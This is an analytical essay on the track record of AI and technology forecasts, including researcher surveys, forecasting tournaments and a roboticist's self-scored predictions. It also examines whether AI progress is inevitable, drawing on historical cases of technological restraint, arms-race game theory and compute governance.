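Accuracy usually falls as forecasts get longer, but how much it falls depends on the subject. It fell sharply in the 2013 study. In Tetlock's study, it fell faster for forecasts about borders than for those about nuclear weapons. In Mullins's study, it didn't fall overall. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. The 30% rule helps explain this result, because it allows a ten-year forecast to be off by three years in either direction and a 30-year forecast by nine, so longer forecasts can miss by more years and still count as successes.

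Measured accuracy also depends heavily on which reports the forecasts come from. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time in Mullins's study, but long-range technology forecasts succeeded only 14% of the time in the 2013 study, although the same consultancy used the same 30% rule in both.

Extending trends did better than expert judgement in both of the consultancy's studies. The two studies aren't independent, since they shared a method, an author and at least one NASA report. Fye and colleagues suggested that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. But in Mullins's data, quantitative methods also did better at predicting whether. By the time of the study, 67% of the events predicted from numerical trends had happened, whether on time or not, against 33% of those predicted by experts.

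Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. But Mullins could measure the error in years only for the 236 events that had happened. Some of the other 187 forecasts were about quantities, such as a country's output in a given year, which can't be early or late. Any predicted inventions that hadn't appeared by 2018 were late, but the average error excludes them. Long-range forecasts may therefore be more optimistic than this result suggests.

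The most consistent finding is that forecasts about computing were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright found this, as did Kott and Perconti for information technologies. Fye and colleagues found it in their 2013 study for computers and for autonomous or robotic machines, but could not explain the difference from their data. Albright's explanation is that computing costs were already falling steadily, which is plausible and fits what Farmer and Lafond found about cost trends.

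If Albright is right, the advantage should carry over to the parts of AI that follow a steady trend, such as the price of computing power. It is less likely to carry over to AGI. "Pervasive business use of computers" was a good forecast in 1967 because computers already existed and only had to become cheaper and spread. Forecasting AGI also requires predicting when machines will gain abilities they don't yet have, which falling prices alone don't determine. The computing forecasts that did well were also mostly about whether something would exist by a distant deadline, which is easier to predict than the year it will arrive.

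All the studies of technology forecasts started from lists of predictions and checked whether each came true, so they could not penalise forecasters for technologies that nobody had predicted. Kott and Perconti consider such misses just as serious as false alarms, because a country that fails to foresee a weapon may face it unprepared. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities might have earned a good grade under the studies' methods despite leaving out programming and mathematics.

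## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

Andrew Ng's table was too cautious about AI, but earlier forecasts by the field's pioneers were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in 1985 no computer could reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph. Alan Turing's guess in 1950 was much more modest but also too early. He thought that by 2000 a computer would pass for a person about 30% of the time in a short typed conversation.

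Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined whether predictions about AI deserve any trust. They used a database of 257 predictions made since the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with human-level abilities, and the researchers reduced each to a single median date. The experts' dates contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts, or from those of predictions that had already failed. The study found no support for the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. It found some support for another, that AI is always about twenty years away, since the most common prediction from both experts and non-experts was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

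Most of the experts in the database must be wrong, because their dates are too far apart for more than a few to be right. This doesn't mean human-level AI is further off than people think. A prediction of 15 to 25 years made in 2012 points to 2027 to 2037, and many current forecasts fall in that range. A correct prediction may not show skill, though, because someone who always predicts 20 years will be right once. The database also consists mostly of people who chose to publish a date, and people with striking views are probably more likely to do that.

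### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reduce that problem by asking a whole group the same question. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 survey in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. That survey used the looser definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions. AI Impacts has since run four rounds of surveys with the stricter definition.

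| Survey round | 50% date for HLMI | Years ahead | 50% date for full automation of labour | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

(The published paper on the 2022 round gives 2060 for HLMI, not 2059.)

The 2022 round had 738 respondents, about a quarter as many as the 2023 round. Portfolio reports that for the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. A 10% response rate could bias the results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows the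 opinions of the people who didn't reply.

Nobody can score these dates yet, but we can check whether the answers are consistent, and often they aren't. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved a year or two earlier, while the date for full automation, which is nearly the same event, moved 28 years later. In 2023, Grace and colleagues added a third approach, asking respondents how far their own fields had come towards human level since they started working in them, then projecting that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. The choice of question changed the date more than any developments in AI between survey rounds did.

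The forecast date for HLMI changed most between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. But for the 32 tasks that both rounds covered, the average date moved only one year earlier, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. Of 18 tasks that researchers had also dated in 2016, 15 now had a later date. Researchers had become much more optimistic about AI as a whole, but hardly more so about individual tasks. Perhaps chatbots had persuaded them that one system could do many different tasks, which matters for HLMI, or perhaps their mood had changed.

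According to Playtech's figures, 66% of the 103 researchers in Cybernews' October 2026 poll said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, and 52% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% therefore gave both answers, which seem to conflict. They may expect the breakthrough very soon, or they may not have thought about the two questions together.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

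The 2016 survey also asked researchers for the years by which narrower tasks had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible for AI, and some of those years have passed. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked 32 of these tasks and judged that AI could do 10 of them by February 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The researchers' answers implied about nine.

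Levermore judged all 32 tasks at the same date, whether or not AI had achieved them, so the early-resolution bias doesn't affect this result. The result is good evidence that, up to early 2023, AI researchers were neither much too optimistic nor much too pessimistic on average. Their errors partly cancelled out, because text generation and coding had advanced faster than they expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

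The researchers' Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.19 in one version of the analysis and 0.21 in another. The version with 0.19 appears to be the later one, because it includes reference scores that came up in a discussion under the other. In that discussion, a reader objected that the researchers had barely beaten chance, since a forecaster could score 0.25 by always saying 50% or by tossing a coin between 0% and 100%. Levermore answered that tossing the coin would score 0.5 and that picking at random among 10%, 50% and 90% would score about 0.36, and the reader accepted this arithmetic.

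Neither baseline is very useful, because both represent random guessing. A harder test is to compare the researchers with someone who knew their overall level of optimism but couldn't tell one task from another. Giving every task the same 29% chance, roughly the average of the researchers' answers, scores 0.215. The researchers' skill against that baseline is 1 − 0.19/0.215, or about 12%. With the other version's score, it would be about 2%. Levermore's method probably understates their skill a little, because it rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one in the survey.

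Levermore also recalculated the score using different dates. The researchers would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.26 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. Shuffling the dates among the tasks at random gave 0.31. This suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first, though Levermore shuffled the dates only once.

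This evidence is limited because Levermore published two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and most of the forecasts that people now cite as far too slow are about the years after that release.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results.

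| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about one in 500 by the experts'. But they were far from independent, since better language models raised all of the scores. At the other extreme, if the results always came together, the chance of all four would be that of the least likely one, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Even then, the superforecasters' estimates made the outcome very unlikely.

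The early-resolution bias weakens the Olympiad result as evidence. That question asked when AI would win gold, so it could have resolved by 2025 only if AI had already won. The benchmark questions asked for the best score by a fixed date, so they would have resolved whatever happened. Without the Olympiad, the average probability rises from 24.6% to 30% for experts and from 9.7% to 12% for superforecasters, so both groups still underestimated progress.

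The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes a year (superforecasters) or 0.60 million tonnes (experts) in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Adjusting their forecasts on the assumption that experts are always too cautious would have made the climate forecasts worse.

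Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate. It probably beat the assumption of no change, but it didn't beat the assumption that trends would continue. These assumptions did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, so the tournament doesn't show that extending trends beats judgement on AI in particular.

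The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-run views to trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions, which covered the first three years, with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. One of the next questions to be resolved is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

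### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, has been forecasting AI since the summer of 2025. Its fourth survey, in November and December 2025, covered LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

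AI overtook the experts' forecast five years early, but the test was so small that the jump in percentages exaggerates how much they underestimated progress. A reader pointed out that it had 15 problems, which means GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved only one each, but they had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two.

In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

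Starting from 1.5 hours and doubling the horizon every seven months, the rate METR had first reported for the years since 2019, gives exactly the experts' 3.4 hours. Doubling every four months gives about 6.4 hours. It's unclear how many panellists did this calculation, but their forecasts fit the older trend after the evidence had shifted towards the newer one.

In 2022, superforecasters predicted slower progress than experts did on every AI result in the table above, but they seem to have learned from their errors. The Forecasting Research Institute found that between the panel's first and eighth surveys, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years before the experts' median date, and AGI by 2047, three years before the experts' date. The experts'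 dates, rather than the superforecasters', may now be the ones to adjust for pessimism.

The panel's results have also been worded carelessly. One question asked panellists what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress when 2030 came, and the average answer was 23%. The panel's first report described this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the average would also be 23% if every panellist were certain of moderate progress and expected 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. After readers complained, the institute corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

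### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Todd also assessed his own forecasts, which predicted faster progress than most but were still too slow. Of the five formal forecasts he assessed, three are within the ranges he gave and two, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low. He predicted a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 23% by the end of 2026, but he puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seemed on track.

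Todd gives two reasons for his early mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a right answer.

This mistake grows quickly. If a score starts at 2% and its odds double every few months, the successive scores are 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72%. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first two would predict 16% for the last score, not 72%. The curve later flattens, so extending its steep middle part would produce the opposite error, with predictions above 100%.

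Revenue also beat most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027, which overall predicted faster progress than has occurred, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year was too high, although the result may still fall within his range.

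Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026 and Todd judged them in October. The early-resolution bias therefore applies. A record score can't fall, so a forecast that was too low may be settled months before one that was too high.

Even allowing for this objection, forecasters underestimated how much work people do with AI's help. Most of the panel expected it to be 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it was 5.7%. The underestimate on FrontierMath is nearly as clear, since AI passed even Todd's relatively high forecast a year early. Together with the tournament's three benchmarks, these results are enough to conclude that forecasters underestimated AI between 2022 and 2026. But most of the surprises have the same cause, the speed-up since 2024, so they don't show that forecasters will also underestimate progress over the next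 few years.

### Predictions that came too early

Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too early applies to companies that build language models. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By November 2026, this was true of Anthropic's own codebase. The forecast was poor on timing, but it was a much better guide to later progress than most people thought when he made it.

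Leaders of companies that build physical machines have done far worse. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. In mid-2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that Tesla's supposedly driverless taxis all had a human driver on board or in a car right behind. Brooks also cites the head of a humanoid robot company who expects 10% of US households to have such a robot by 2030, which would mean around 13 million robots.

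Independent experts have made the same kind of error. Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists by 2021, but it had not replaced any by then. AI 2027 also overestimated how well AI would fix software problems by mid-2025. Both forecasts had fixed dates that have passed, so they count as failures under any rule. They show that forecasts outside hardware have been too early as well. The coding forecast was off by months, while the radiology forecast is already off by at least five years.

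### Growth and jobs

Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had them. The commentator Richard Hanania argues that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, and that this makes the lack of growth and job losses more puzzling.

Part of the answer is that AI is still a small part of the economy. The $100 billion in annualised revenue is less than 0.1% of world output. If workers use AI for 5.7% of their tasks and it saves, for illustration, a quarter of the time on each, the total saving is about 1.4% of working time, spread over several years. Economists would struggle to distinguish that from ordinary fluctuations. The panel's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. At the same rate, it would save 4.5% of working time, which would be noticeable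 but would not transform the economy. AI that did whole jobs without a worker would have a much larger effect.

National totals can also hide changes in particular jobs. At the top 15 technology companies, people with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires in 2023 and 7% by late 2025. Some panellists partly blamed AI, and others pointed to the wider economy. The median expert expects the share to stay close to 7% until 2040.

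Forecasters deserve only modest credit for expecting no large effect so far, because "little will change" is the baseline forecast in most years. It would have been right about nearly every technology for its first few years, including those that later transformed the economy. Being right about 2026 also doesn't favour people who expect little change by 2035 over those who expect a great deal, because both groups mostly expected little change by 2026.

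### A sceptic's scorecard

Few critics of AI forecasts have tracked their own predictions as carefully as Brooks, who led robotics research at MIT and co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that they have held up pretty well, but that he was a little too optimistic overall, even though many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic.

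Brooks's record is hard to assess by the standards applied to other forecasters, because he gave no probabilities and most of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" some year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have done at least as well. A prediction also counts as correct if its year is much too early. For example, Brooks predicted that robots able to give elderly people several kinds of physical help would arrive no earlier than 2028, and he now thinks they are much further away than that.

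Predictions that give a date range are more informative. Brooks predicted that the generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers about it. He counts this prediction as a success because large language models became famous in 2023 and rest on a paper from 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models, and at the start of 2023 he was still thinking of a different approach. A strict judge might also not count the prediction as correct, because language models are a form of deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as built on the same kind of networks.

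He sometimes grades himself harshly too. He had expected that conversational agents that have long-term context and don't fall into obvious patterns would be in use by 2025. He marks this as too optimistic because language models have no lasting memory of their own. But by then ChatGPT could draw on notes from earlier conversations, which a lenient judge would have counted as long-term context.

Driverless taxis are the most awkward case. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, appears to offer one already. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks uses Waymo to illustrate what he calls "hemming and hawing", where things seem to have arrived early but are not what their promoters had promised. Waymo's cars rely on remote staff who can tell them,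 for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for help that some blocked junctions while they waited.

Brooks is right that this is less than companies promised. But he introduced the category years after making the prediction, and a passenger in a car with nobody in the driver's seat would probably call it driverless. Tetlock's solution of scoring disputed cases both ways would work here. Brooks partly did this for a related prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He counted services like Waymo's and found that he was still going to be right.

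Brooks attributes his successes to recognizing that new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy move at different speeds. He thinks people go wrong by assuming they move together. This fits the record of other forecasters well, since many underestimated how quickly language models would improve, while people who predicted robots and driverless cars everywhere expected them too soon. It also explains why Brooks did best on machines that have to work in streets and homes. His 2018 list made no predictions about writing software or proving theorems, so his scorecard contains no mistakes about either.

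## Whether AI progress is irreversible

Some people think it hardly matters when AI advances arrive, because progress is irreversible and nobody can stop it. At a US Senate hearing, William Dally of the chip company Nvidia testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since researchers have published the algorithms and anyone can send software around the world. In the same series of hearings, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes both men and argues that a belief in inevitability affected how senators saw their job.

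Dally gave good reasons to think that nobody can take back existing AI, but they lend much less support to the idea that nobody can stop companies from building better AI.

### What "irreversible" can mean

The word "irreversible" conflates four claims about AI: that people can't unlearn how to build it, that nobody can recall a released system, that nobody can stop further progress, and that nobody can change its timing.

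The claim about knowledge is close to true, because thousands of researchers know how to train a language model and the main methods are public. Whether anyone can recall a system depends on how its developer released it. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights (its parameters), other people can keep copies indefinitely.

Neither fact means progress must continue. A developer who knows how to build a larger model still needs chips, electricity, money and permission. Chemists still know how to make the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, but governments agreed to phase them out and factories stopped nearly all production. Nobody can delete all the copies of a released model, but those copies don't improve on their own.

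Even if AI progress can't be stopped, people may be able to delay it or speed it up. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suspects that people who discuss AI risk often overlook this and treat any delay as worthless unless it lasts forever, although ten extra years would make a real difference.

### The argument for inevitability

The boldest recent case that AI progress is irreversible comes from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

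Barnett and his co-authors begin by arguing that an invention can't be made before its prerequisites exist, as the telescope couldn't be before people could grind lenses, but that it usually follows quickly once they do. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

They also argue that if one inventor or society doesn't take a step, another will, because several people often invent the same thing at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies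 and standing armies.

The next premise is that countries lose ground to their rivals if they abstain from a powerful technology. They can give up a technology that has good substitutes, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. AI could in principle do any task, so a country without it would fall far behind. Barnett and colleagues conclude that full automation will come whatever anyone decides. But they allow that people may be able to delay it, and they want to hasten it, which would make no sense if its timing were fixed.

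Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes a more careful claim, the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. A neglected capability becomes easier to reach as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough.

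Bostrom explains that the conjecture would be false if a technology were physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or if people could develop it but never did. The conjecture doesn't imply that anyone will use a capability once they have it, and it allows people to change the order in which capabilities arrive. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can choose which technologies to develop first.

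### Testing the premises

Inventions don't always quickly follow their prerequisites. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according to Grace nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives the example of the flying shuttle, a simple improvement to the loom that appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years. A determinist can reply that some prerequisite must have been missing, but the premise that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites is true by definition, and can't be used to predict anything, if "prerequisite" means whatever an invention turned out to be waiting for.

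Simultaneous invention is better evidence, but it mainly shows that no single inventor is essential. Suppose ten teams are working on a problem and each has an independent 10% chance of solving it in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If one team gives up, it is still 61%, but if nine give up, it falls to 10%. The case of Bell and Gray shows that stopping one of them would not have stopped the telephone, but not what would have happened if every government had banned it.

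So a lot depends on the premise about rivals, which Grace examines with a simple game. Each of two players chooses whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Grace then changes the game so that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units and neither can take anything from the other. The table gives one player's average result.

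| Choices | Ordinary arms race | 50% chance of disaster if anyone builds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 |

In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building, whatever its rival does. With a 50% chance of disaster, each side should instead match its rival's choice, so a promise not to build that each side can verify might be enough to stop both.

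With the same payoffs and a chance of disaster p, building yields 9(1 − p) − 11p on average if the rival abstains, which is positive only if p is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is better than abstaining unless p is above 90%. Grace invented the payoffs and doesn't claim that they are realistic. If a disaster meant losing 100 units instead of ten, the 45% threshold would fall to about 8%, which is within the 5% to 10% range Grace gives for the median AI researcher's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity.

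The game therefore supports Mechanize only if players hold certain beliefs. A player who thinks AI is safe sees an ordinary arms race and builds. A cautious rival may then have to build too, since the threshold for abstaining against a builder is still 90%. One confident optimist can keep a race going, but the race isn't inevitable, because persuading that optimist or checking what they are doing would change the outcome.

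### Five technologies that people held back

AI Impacts, which runs the surveys of AI researchers, has collected cases in which people seemed to have strong reasons to pursue a technology and didn't. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that AI Impacts has investigated and more than a dozen that it hasn't. The largest is geoengineering, which could cool the planet by, for example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even the experiments needed to test it.

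A good test of inevitability needs to establish how strong the temptation was as well as what people gave up.

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiments that combined genes from different organisms. According to *Trust in Science*, one type gave self-copying pieces of DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other joined such pieces to DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but all complied. Seven months later, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to let the research proceed under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says the moratorium slowed progress only briefly.

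Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium, but useful products were years away. The NIH also paid for most of the research and could withhold funds from anyone who broke the rules. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, adds that the scientists acted before any entrenched opposition had formed. He doubts that the method would work on questions where people have strong economic interests or deep ethical disagreements. The case shows that researchers can change the timing of their own work. It provides little evidence about whether a technology can be stopped, because nobody was trying to stop this one. The researchers wanted time to assess the risks, which most scientists now think were very small.

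**Human germline editing** changes an embryo's genes, and so changes what the resulting person passes on to their children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos, and a Chinese court jailed him for three years. Making such babies is illegal in the United States. Grace notes that many countries have held back without any explicit agreement, even though the technology could make them more competitive.

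That restraint has lasted eight years since He's announcement, but it applies to babies more than to research, and a ban on use has not stopped people from learning how to edit embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a visit to Origin Genomics in New York, where scientists test gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to spare families from inherited diseases such as Huntington's. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Tie started the company after Tie's previous one closed in March because of a conflict between its founders.

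The temptation to edit embryos is moderate, because many couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already screen embryos instead, and a country that edited embryos for intelligence would wait decades for any benefit. Barnett and colleagues make the same point about human cloning, which they accept as an apparent counterexample to their view. They argue that one generation of restraint is weak evidence about technologies that bring immediate benefits. That is fair, but it also means that cloning can't count as evidence for inevitability.

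New nuclear plants in the United States were getting cheaper until about 1970, when public opposition and tighter regulation began to reverse the trend. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety oversight made US plants ten times as expensive to build, and that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the country tens of billions of dollars a year. Because companies built fewer plants, they learned less about building them cheaply, and the high price discouraged further construction.

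Americans have thus held back nuclear power, a valuable technology, for half a century, though they never gave it up and still get nearly a fifth of their electricity from it. Mechanize answers that coal, gas and oil were good substitutes. That is a strong but incomplete answer for electricity, because air pollution from the substitutes has killed thousands of people a year. The country accepted that large loss, which was spread across the population and mostly went unnoticed.

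**Supersonic airliners.** Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the US aviation regulator banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because of the noise. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service. Concorde's last commercial flight was in 2003, and there has been no supersonic passenger service since. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to lift the ban.

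Supersonic passenger flight went out of use for more than twenty years after Concorde retired. But airlines had little commercial reason to keep Concorde flying, since it burned a great deal of fuel to carry about a hundred people. Noise rules removed many of the best routes, and high costs might have ended the service even without those rules. The case is therefore better evidence that people can withdraw machines than that they can give up profitable ones. Two airlines could retire Concorde by grounding a handful of aircraft, but nobody can withdraw an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded.

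The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, report that 188 states have joined the convention and that there is no documented case since 1975 of one state attacking another with a biological agent. They also note that the convention has no provisions for verification.

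The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's original sponsors, took advantage of this by secretly expanding its programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. The military incentive to cheat wasn't very strong for a country with nuclear weapons, since diseases act slowly and can spread back to the attacker, but the Soviet government cheated anyway. This is the strongest evidence for Mechanize's premise about rivals, but American leaders went without biological weapons throughout and their country didn't fall behind.

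People gave up most where they had substitutes, where the benefits were slow to arrive, or where nobody could collect them. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show real resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who could have collected the benefits. A vaccine company, for example, would not have earned most of the value of ending a pandemic a month sooner.

Barnett and colleagues propose nuclear weapons as the proper test, because they have no substitute. Several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. But Maas counts between 31 and 38 states that pursued or considered nuclear weapons, most of which abandoned the idea. Many had a powerful ally to protect them, and the strongest states never disarmed. The record therefore suggests that most countries can forgo an overwhelming advantage under the right conditions, but it gives little reason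 to expect that the leaders of a race will.

None of these lists can show how often attempts to control a technology succeed, because Mechanize picked famous failures, such as Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint. Maas adds that people remember weapons that exist and forget those that engineers proposed but never built, so restraint is probably more common than it seems.

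### How AI differs

The commercial incentive to develop AI is stronger than in any of the five cases. Companies can collect much of the value themselves, and they earn money at every stage of development. Maas observes that past projects were easier to abandon when they required long development with no profitable product along the way. AI development may also be harder to detect. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear power station is obvious early in its construction, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

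On the other hand, the most advanced AI depends on equipment that very few companies can make. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) analyses how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international halt to frontier training. He isn't the Barnett of the Mechanize essay.) A few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, using memory and machinery from a handful of suppliers. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Governments could monitor these factories and data centres much more easily than they could monitor every biology laboratory.

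Controlling chips limits the training of AI models far better than their use. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Even if a company never releases its model, it can't prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy, because training spreads copies across many chips.

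The control also weakens as methods improve. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. If it falls threefold each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and a single chip in ten or eleven. At a factor of 60, it would need a single chip in less than three years. Such rates may not last that long, and restrictions on research could slow them, but nobody knows how to verify such restrictions reliably.

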